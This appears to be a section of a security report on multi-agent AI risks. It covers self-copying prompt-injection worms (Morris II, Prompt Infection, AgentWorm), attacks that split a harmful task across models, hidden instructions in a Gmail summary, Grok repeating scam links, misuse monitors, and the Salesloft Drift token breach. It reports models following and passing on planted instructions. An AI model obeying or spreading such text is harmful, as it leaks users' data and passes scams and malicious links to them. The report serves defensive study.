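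The removed agent was also the one that had edited records in the ticket test, but customers can still build agents with similar powers. AppOmni recommends reviewing each new agent before deployment. To address second-order prompt injection, that review must also cover the other agents in the team, because a new agent that can only read tickets may still be able to recruit one that can change them.

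## Prompts that copy themselves from one assistant to the next

In the ServiceNow ticket test, one agent enlisted another, but the planted instructions stayed in the ticket. Such instructions can spread further if they tell the model to repeat them. The model writes them into its output, the automation stores or sends that output, and another model later reads the copy and repeats it. Researchers call such text a self-replicating prompt or an AI worm, after the computer worms that copy themselves from machine to machine.

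### What a prompt needs in order to spread

For a prompt to spread between assistants, a model must reproduce its instructions closely enough that they still work. The copy must then reach a place where another assistant can find it, such as an inbox or a shared folder, and that assistant must read it during a later task.

Such a prompt would spread poorly from the support desk described earlier, because the desk replies only to the sender and any copy would go back to the attacker. It could spread more easily if model B searched old emails for help with each answer. The search could then turn up the attacker's email while model B was answering another customer, and model B could copy the instructions into its reply to that customer.

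Removing any one of the conditions stops the spread. If model B can only choose from fixed replies, it can't copy the instructions. If an employee deletes the odd text from a draft, the copied instructions aren't sent. If the customer's own assistant never searches stored mail, the copy stays in the inbox and has no effect.

### Morris II and the email assistants

The first well-known experiment was Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. It was named after the Morris worm of 1988, which infected roughly 10% of all connected computers within 24 hours (Edwards, 2026, *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next*).

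Cohen and colleagues built an email assistant that searches a user's old messages for relevant material before it writes a draft, much as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. They gave it the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, with 100 real emails each, and planted one more email in every mailbox. In the revised version of the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 3,000 drafts. A third were new messages on a given subject, a third expanded text the employee had written, and a third replied to incoming mail.

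The researchers calculated an overall success rate by multiplying how often the search found the planted email, how often the model copied the email's instructions exactly, and how often the draft included private data from the mailbox. When the search supplied 20 emails, the overall rate was about 20% for replies and expanded texts. It was lower for new messages, because searching with only a subject line found the planted email less often.

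This figure could be too low, since it includes only exact copies of the prompt and a reworded copy might also work. But it measures drafts rather than infected people, and the prompt spreads only if someone or something sends the draft and the recipient has an assistant that stores incoming mail and searches it later.

In a second test, the researchers passed the prompt along chains of 20 employees. The model copied it and added private data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. After that, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64% by the last step. The researchers calculated these rates as if the search found the planted email every time, so the rates measure how well the prompt survives copying, not how likely a 20-step chain is.

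The stolen data went to the next recipient in the chain, not to the attacker, so the likely harm was embarrassment. Cohen and colleagues tested only their own assistant to avoid releasing a worm. They also built a filter that flags model output that repeats the input too closely. It caught every copy in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

### Prompt Infection among cooperating agents

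*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work together inside one application. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing planted instructions, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. All the agents ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Self-copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that setup, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying ones could reach the whole chain. Copying mattered less when every agent saw the full conversation, and in longer chains it made data theft slightly less successful, probably because the agents had to reproduce the prompt on top of an already complicated task.

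GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not safer overall than GPT-3.5. It was better at recognising planted instructions and ignored them in 66% of the failed attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed for other reasons, such as the model copying the text incompletely or taking no action. But when GPT-4o accepted the instructions, it carried them out more accurately.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. When the planted text also manipulated how agents rated the importance of their memories, one infected agent was enough to infect a town of ten in about five turns and a town of 20 in about six. Without the manipulation, GPT-4o rated the text's importance at 1.94 out of 10. Agents still copied and delivered it, but each recalled only three memories at a time, so they stopped recalling it and the infection died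 out after three turns.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced attack success by only 5%. A special symbol marking text from other agents still let 76% of attacks through when used alone, but the label and symbol together stopped every attack in the test. Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past the labels.

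### What newer models do

These experiments used models that are now old, but the problem persists with later ones. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) rebuilt the Morris II attack with newer open models, including Falcon3, released in December 2024. It warned that planted text would be difficult to detect if it resembled a user's ordinary emails. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how such attacks can spread through stored files from one agent product to another.

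*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-copying prompt on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can edit its own startup instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the prompt from spreading, so an assistant could pass it on without doing any visible damage. Written warnings reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Running the assistant in a temporary environment where it could not change its permanent settings reduced the success rate to zero.

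*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether a prompt can spread between assistants that never communicate. The researchers simulated 36 groups of three to 12 people, each with an OpenClaw assistant that had its own private memory. The only link between the assistants was the files their users exchanged, such as a report that one person wrote and another asked their assistant to read. One file contained planted instructions. To pass them on, an assistant had to save them in memory and then include them in a later, unrelated file.

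| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The attacker had considerable help in these tests. An outside service restored a clean copy of the instructions in each new file, because copies made from memory alone degrade as they pass between assistants. Letting assistants contact only approved addresses would block that service. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model. They needed 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. By then, the prompt was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of Grok runs.

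In OpenAI's tests, indirect prompt injection succeeded against Luna 2.94% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In the file-sharing test, the planted file infected at least one assistant in 80% of Luna's runs. Tuning helps explain the gap. OpenAI averaged over many attacks, while the file-sharing researchers refined a single one for Luna, so the two tests measure different things.

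Other researchers are less worried. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied pairs of agents that exchange messages and remember past sessions only through files. It found the risks easy to mitigate at present, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The file-sharing experiment partly supports that view. An off-the-shelf classifier that checked memories before the assistant saved them flagged every infected one from the main attack, along with four of 24 harmless ones. However, OpenClaw does not run such a check by default.

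### The reproduction number

Whether a prompt spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, R, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. R is the average number of new infections each infected assistant causes. Early infections tend to multiply if R is above 1, but they die out if it is below 1.

Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 people before somebody removes the planted text. One email in five carries a working copy, as in Morris II, and half the recipients use an assistant that will store and reread it. The number of emails and the share of recipients are invented for this example.

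R = 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2

One infected assistant then infects two more, those two infect four, and the fifth generation has 32. If somebody finds the planted text after eight emails instead, R falls to 8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the outbreak ends after an average of five infections, including the first.

A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without stopping every copy. The defences in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 31.2% to 4.2% in a system of six agents. If they reduced copying in the same proportion, an R of 2 would fall to about 0.27. The injections that still succeeded could leak a company's data, but the prompt would be unlikely to spread far.

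R also changes during an outbreak. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured early values of 1.3 to 2.1, but R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. These values are averages, and the spread was uneven. The most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the spread, while 53% infected nobody. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, since the assistant may read the same file again. Checking the most widely shared files first would be a better use of limited staff time.

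### Two groups that are safe only when apart

A single R can mislead when a company has several kinds of agent. Matsuoka illustrates this with networked agents, which can send messages or write to shared memory, and more isolated agents, which use tools and read some of the networked agents' output. The table gives the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it.

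| Infection from → to | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Networked → networked | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Networked → isolated | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Isolated → networked | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Isolated → isolated | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Matsuoka chose all eight values for illustration, and none is a measurement. A tester who examined each class separately would find that an infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others in one class and 0.45 in the other. Both are below 1, so the tester would conclude that a prompt could not keep spreading in either class. If 100 agents in each class started out infected and the classes could not infect each other, those 200 agents would infect 120 others, those 120 would infect about 77 more, and those 77 would infect about 51.

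Connecting the classes reverses the result, and the infection now grows. The first 200 agents infect 130 networked agents (75 + 55) and 85 isolated ones (40 + 45), or 215 in total. The next generation has about 235 and the one after that 256. Growth settles at a factor of 1.092 per generation. This is the reproduction number for the two classes together, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of infection rates.

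When both classes are below the threshold on their own, Matsuoka gives a test for whether feedback between them pushes them above it. The infection grows if the product of the two between-class rates is greater than the product of the amounts by which each class's own rate falls short of 1. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the infection grows.

The controls include isolating messages, quarantining imported files, preventing changes to stored instructions and removing infections faster. Together they reduce the factor to 0.381. The example lowers all four rates at once, so it does not show how much each control contributes. But cutting only the isolated-to-networked rate from 0.55 to 0.10 would reduce the factor to 0.85. A company might therefore stop the growth by closing one connection, if it knew which connection completed the loop.

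### What has happened outside laboratories

No public report among these sources confirms that a self-copying prompt has spread through real companies' systems. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and concluded that Morris II did not demonstrate an uncontrolled outbreak on public email, and that AgentWorm did not demonstrate spread across the internet.

The closest public signs of self-copying prompts came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a January 2026 report by Riegler and Gautam of 506 posts there within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. The count does not show that any agent followed or copied the instructions.

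On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-copying prompts that worked on its models. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI had given its automated attacker the explicit goal of making a model repeat the injection. OpenAI found the prompts in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, and the examples spread through email, files and Slack messages. It now trains future models to resist self-copying prompts as well.

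Ordinary malware is a different problem, even when it makes use of AI tools, and it has already reached real victims. Matsuoka describes three cases involving packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download. The first and third also involved AI coding assistants:

- In August 2025, malicious Nx packages ran AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers to help find sensitive files.
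- In November 2025, researchers identified Shai-Hulud 2.0, a conventional worm that stole login credentials and compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads.
- In May 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages and changed the settings of coding assistants so that its code would run again.

In the two Shai-Hulud cases, the malware copied itself using program code, so it could spread even if every language model ignored planted instructions. The Nx malware used the assistants to search for files, not to copy itself.

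A language model can also be part of the malware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that used its own model to plan break-ins. In seven-day runs on a closed network, it spread to an average of 20.4 computers and copied itself through up to seven generations. The worm exploited weaknesses in the computers it attacked, so security updates and separating networks can block it. Neither would stop a self-copying prompt that travels in ordinary emails between assistants with permission to read and send them.

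## Combining models to produce what neither would alone

Unlike a self-copying prompt, which must keep its wording to spread, content laundering causes harm through what a model changes or leaves out. The output no longer shows where the material came from or what it is for, so the next model, filter or reader accepts it. The term covers three quite different problems.

Someone may split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and give them to different models, so that no piece reveals the task's purpose. A model may rewrite a stranger's text and drop the signs that a stranger wrote it. A trusted service may also repeat a stranger's content under its own name. Labelling each text with its author would help someone who reads a summary of an email, but it would do nothing to stop a split task, because the same person openly asks for every piece.

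### The 2024 experiments with pairs of models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a task across several models. The attacker queries one model at a time and sees each answer before choosing the next model and prompt. The attacker wins if any output meets a fixed definition of harm, and loses if none does within a set number of rounds. With only one model, this is an ordinary misuse test. A second model helps the attacker only if its strengths differ from the first one's.

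The researchers paired a frontier model, which is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, with a weak model, which usually complies but lacks skill. They gave the frontier model only tasks that were harmless on their own, so it never broke its rules and nobody had to trick it.

Researchers also need to limit the attacker's own abilities. If an attacker who could write a harmful program unaided had a model copy it out, researchers would learn nothing about the models. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly studied automated attacks, in which a person chooses one strategy in advance and gives no further help.

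In the main experiment, the attacker wanted code that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. The frontier models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open models. The researchers compared every pairing with two baselines, a single model given the whole task and a single model given the same task in pieces. They used the second baseline to check whether any gain came from splitting the task or from combining the models.

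| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Alone, Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model, never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Together, they succeeded in 42.7%. Splitting the task but using only one model made little difference to Llama and made Mistral and Mixtral worse, so the gain came from combining the models.

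Mixtral gained nothing from Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest frontier model. Its six-point gain with Opus is small enough to be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk grows as either model improves, but the table supports this only loosely. For example, Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B version with every partner.

GPT-4 graded whether each program both worked and contained the intended flaw. Having experts check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and even some of the researchers found the code hard to assess. If GPT-4 favoured polished code, any pair that included Claude should have scored higher, but Mixtral did not gain from Haiku. Occasional grading errors also can't explain a jump from about 3% to 43%.

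In a second experiment, which did not depend on GPT-4, the researchers combined OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with the older, open Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce sexually explicit pictures. They labelled the pictures by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each one. On three sets of 100 captions, the pair succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases, compared with at most 4%, 2% and 12% for either model alone.

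Combining Mixtral with Opus did help in a third experiment, on 130 hacking scripts. The success rate rose from 10.8% with Mixtral alone to 21.5% with both models, again as graded by GPT-4. Whether combining models helps therefore depends on the task as well as the models.

### Harder tasks and newer models

These models are now old, and the tasks were fairly easy. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches or open models without safeguards could solve most existing safety tests. A strong model adds little on such tests, so they can't show how much it helps an attacker. From 4,800 generated candidates, the paper kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, models with safeguards refused to answer, and strong models without safeguards could answer.

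GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. The direct score understates what an attacker could do without GPT-5, because refusals counted as wrong answers and the questions were multiple choice. A fairer comparison is with the weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing, and splitting still scored much higher than that.

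Splitting had a much smaller advantage over jailbreaks on models that were easier to jailbreak. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting reached 65.6%, slightly below the best jailbreak's 67.3%. This pattern fits a prediction by Jones and colleagues that combining models may remain useful to attackers after jailbreaks become difficult. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, which means many did not look harmless enough to get past it.

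A later experiment, reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), used agents. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but it solved 36.7–40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of the job. The weaker model managed the stronger ones, which did the work without knowing its purpose.

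An attacker may not need the strong model during the attack. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained an open model on harmless answers from a guarded frontier model. On tasks involving dangerous chemicals, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. After training, the open model works alone, so the frontier model's developer has no further chance to notice misuse. Training on harmful answers worked better, however, so the safeguards did reduce the danger.

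Real attackers also divide their work. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes groups that use different AI models at different points in an operation. In an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security work. Attackers can therefore split up an operation using a single model, as long as something outside the model keeps track of the plan. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper.

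### How developers look for split tasks

Most safety monitors examine one conversation at a time, which works when a single request reveals the harm but not when a harmful task is split across many conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through a split task often does something harmful in itself, such as obtaining login details, several steps before the end. A monitor can then intervene without working out the full plan.

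In other cases, a developer has to compare requests. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that remembers each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. This raised one model's score for distinguishing between harmful and harmless users from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor gave more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. It also needed the provider to know which requests came from the same person.

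The monitor in the 2026 study compares requests across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model checks the most suspicious items together to see whether they belong to one attack. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

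That is an improvement, but a service with a million harmless conversations a day would still interrupt 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

Better monitors of this kind will face a limit, which *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically. Suppose three unconnected accounts each ask for one piece of a forbidden task. One person may control all three, or three strangers may each need one piece for a legitimate reason. The provider receives the same requests in the same order either way, so any rule based on those requests must treat the two situations alike. Allowing all three requests lets an attacker complete the task, while blocking one may turn away an innocent customer.

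A provider can't solve this by reading requests more intelligently, because an attacker's requests are identical to a legitimate customer's. It can still do fairly well if most legitimate customers return through accounts it recognises, since it can be stricter with new accounts. But this advantage disappears once an attacker can retry after each refusal and learn what gets through.

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on 91 tasks that models refuse, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker that learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach.

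The proof assumes that attackers can open accounts the provider cannot link to each other, and that the provider sees only the requests. Reliable identity checks, a charge for each new account or control over how customers use the answers would give the provider the evidence it lacks. Each would also make the service less private or less convenient for everyone else.

Developers have begun to change how they store data for this reason. Since releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic says its safeguards can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. The company expected business customers to dislike the rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

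OpenAI agrees about the problem but wants to avoid keeping customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, and that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to look for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

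Anthropic has since offered a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this plan, a business can store the logs in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems search them. Any warnings go to the customer, which works well if someone has stolen an employee's login but much less well if the customer is the attacker. In the meantime, eligible customers can use even the latest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, without data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic still checks their requests as they arrive, but it has no stored history to compare them with.

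In the pairs of models that Jones and colleagues tested, neither company would see how an attacker used the other model. An attacker can run an open model on a private computer, where no provider keeps logs.

### A false warning in a Gmail summary

A chain can also make an attacker's content appear to come from a trusted source, even when nobody has split a task between models. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published in July, describes a researcher's demonstration in Gmail, where Google's Gemini model can summarise messages. An email contained instructions that Gemini could read but the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a security warning that appeared to come from Google and urged the recipient to phone a number, which a fraudster could have answered.

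This was indirect prompt injection, but the model's output went to a person. Someone who opens an email can see the sender's address and use it to judge the message. The summary placed the stranger's warning alongside Gemini's own sentences, with nothing to show who had written it.

The case only partly meets the test for a composition failure, because Gemini obeyed the email when it should have only summarized it. The email filter had less to catch because the message contained no link or attachment and its visible text was harmless.

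Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Tom's Guide reported that some protections were still to come and that Google had no evidence of real attacks. Blocking links would not have stopped the demonstration, which used a phone number. Google now says in its help pages that Gemini may warn the user, leave out malicious content or decline to summarise an email.

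All of these measures require Gemini to detect the attack. Figueroa also recommends removing invisible text before the model reads an email, and displaying quoted text separately from the model's own words. Separating the text would help even if Gemini failed to detect the attack, because the reader could see that the warning came from the email. Separation is harder when a summary paraphrases the sender and combines several messages in one sentence.

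### Links that Grok repeated

Gemini's false warning was a demonstration, but criminals used a similar weakness on the social network X, which bans links in promoted posts. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports the security company Guardio's finding that some advertisers hid links in a part of their video posts that X apparently did not scan. They then asked Grok, X's AI assistant, about the video, and Grok displayed the link in its public reply.

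Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The links led through advertising networks to scams and to software that steals personal information. X suspended accounts for breaking its rules, but often only after several days of constant posting. The report does not include a count of victims.

When Grok repeated the link from under the video, it gave the link credibility as well as visibility, because the link now came from Grok's account instead of an unknown advertiser's. Nati Tal, who leads Guardio's research, pointed out that X's systems treat the Grok account as trusted, and that a link repeated there can gain a better reputation with search engines.

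Somebody asked Grok about a video, and it answered with information attached to the post. This required no hidden instructions, so a model that resisted every prompt injection might have given the same answer. The mistake was to treat a reply from X's own assistant as safer than the advertisement it was based on.

X's advertising filter also had an ordinary gap, which a tester could have found without Grok by placing a link in each part of a post. Closing that gap would have stopped this version of the scheme. But Grok can read material from many places, so X also needed to check the links in Grok's replies. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer security team, recommended link checks and reported that fixes were under way.

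### Whether testing each model separately is enough

In a study whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025, Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models individually for misuse is inadequate. Their coding experiment supports the narrower claim that such tests cannot rule out misuse of models in combination. Opus scored zero and Llama 2 70B at most 3.3%, but the pair scored 42.7%, which nobody could have predicted from the individual scores. A related theorem, described below, applies to combined capabilities in general.

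One objection is that the weak model is the real problem. This is convincing for Mistral and Mixtral, which produced the flawed code about a quarter of the time without help. They were hardly safe, and testing them individually would have shown that. Llama 2 70B better supports the argument by Jones and colleagues, since it appeared safe only because it lacked skill that Opus could supply.

Testers could allow for this by assessing a weak model with help from a stronger one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes something close to this for models that anyone can download. It would assess them by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of them through further training, not by how they behave on release. Adding a stronger model's help to that assessment would have revealed the risk in the Llama case.

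But even if the weak model is at fault, it may not be possible to fix. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, while people who have downloaded an open one can remove its safeguards. The frontier developer may therefore be the only one still able to intervene, even if its model was not at fault.

Another objection is that ordinary tools also help with harmless pieces of work. A search engine, a textbook or an unsuspecting freelancer could have supplied much of what Opus did in exercises suited to an advanced programming class. Jones and colleagues did not compare Opus with any of these, so the jump from 3% to 43% shows how much Opus helped Llama, but not how much it would help a person with an internet connection. The objection is weaker for difficult tasks such as the 2025 biology questions, which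 the researchers chose because weak models couldn't answer them. Even there, a model that refused every useful piece would also turn away students, researchers and programmers with legitimate reasons to ask.

No developer sees the attacker's whole chain. Testing more combinations before release helps, but 100 models form 4,950 pairs, and each new model adds at least 100 more. A developer would have to choose a few representative partners and would miss others. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating combination tests for as long as a model remains available, since a partner released later could make it more dangerous. Testing models individually is still useful for finding those that are dangerous alone and for checking whether safeguards work.

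X and Google were in a much better position to test their combined systems than a developer who has to anticipate which models strangers will use. X controlled both the advertising filter and Grok, and Google controlled both Gmail and Gemini. Each could have entered a banned link or a hidden instruction at one end and checked the output at the other, whether or not a rule required it. A company that builds a support desk from other firms' models can run the same kind of test, because it chose and connected the components itself.

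## The Salesloft Drift breach and other attacks through connected software

A company can test its own chain and still lose data because a supplier failed to protect an access token. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a website chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, and used them to copy records from companies that had connected Drift to their systems. Unlike EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed before any known use, this attack had victims, and several of them published what they found.

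### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Drift puts a chat window on a company's website. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used it to let visitors contact the company, and had linked it to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its support tickets. Drift held the access token for this link. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app, although connecting it meant trusting Salesloft's cloud systems with a token that gave access to their records.

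The attackers started with GitHub, where Salesloft stored its code. They had access from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's account on AWS and took the customers' tokens. According to SpecterOps, Salesloft also used GitHub to store the secrets for running its software, so anyone who controlled its GitHub account could also get into AWS.

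Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Mandiant's final summary confirms that the attackers searched for secrets and stole them along with code. It doesn't explain how they first got into GitHub, a gap CyberScoop had pointed out in September.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest activity in Mandiant's timeline |
| 8 August | Theft from customers' Salesforce accounts begins |
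| 9 August | The attackers read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The attackers copy Cloudflare's support tickets |
| 18 August | Last day of theft that Google and Salesloft report |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email product |
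| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

The first detailed account of the theft, Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates it from 8 August "through at least" 18 August. Cloudflare's investigation found the attackers in the company's Salesforce account between 12 and 17 August, which supports these dates.

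In its early notices, Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. This was wrong, because the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to company mailboxes, and used them to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were safe but one of its email accounts had been exposed this way. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

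### How many companies lost data, and what the attackers wanted

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later Hacker News report (2025). The lower figure includes only companies that had spoken publicly, and the higher one may include companies where the attackers tried and failed, so neither is a count of thefts. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) both refer to hundreds of affected organisations.

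The attackers copied information about accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. At Palo Alto Networks, a security company, this was mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic case data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, such as passwords and cloud service keys, which they searched for in the stolen data. The FBI's alert of 12 September, *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), uses Google's label for the attackers, UNC6395.

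Customers sometimes paste credentials into support tickets when asking for help, which makes the tickets useful to attackers. Cloudflare does not ask for credentials, but it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. These tokens let software make changes to a customer's Cloudflare account. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. The attackers spent several days studying how Cloudflare's support system worked, then copied the tickets in just over three minutes.

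The attackers may also have used what they stole from one company against another. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the attackers may have stolen it from another company that used Drift.

### Why no model had to be deceived

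The attackers didn't need to send a message to Drift, which press reports described as an AI chat agent. With the stolen tokens, they could request records directly from Salesforce, which accepted the tokens as valid and returned the data they allowed. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. The same attack would have worked if the chatbot had resisted every prompt injection, or if it had been replaced by a contact form that held the same token.

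The breach does not meet the test for a composition failure. Salesloft failed to protect its GitHub account and its customers' tokens, and better protection there would have prevented the theft without any change to Salesforce or the customers' systems. But the connections increased the harm, because a break-in at one supplier gave the attackers access to the customer records of many companies whose only mistake was trusting that supplier. Without the connections, the attackers would have had only Salesloft's code and whatever Drift itself stored.

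Drift was technically separate from Salesloft's main sales product, which limited the damage inside Salesloft. Mandiant verified the separation and found only limited reconnaissance in the main product.

### Scope, lifetime and revocation

A token's scope is the set of things it allows its holder to do. A chat window might need to record a visitor's contact details and find the right salesperson. The token stolen from Cloudflare's Drift connection also allowed its holder to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count the account's users and export the text of support tickets in bulk. The Copilot Studio agents described earlier also had much broader permissions than their job required. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application the least access it needs and never to connect one through an administrator's account.

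A company can limit a chat product's access only so far if the product must read existing tickets to answer questions about them. The company could still block bulk exports, since answering one customer never requires copying every ticket.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that tokens like these outlast ordinary login sessions and bypass multi-factor authentication, the second check a person must pass when logging in. Shortening the lifetime of each access token would have done little to stop this attack, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens.

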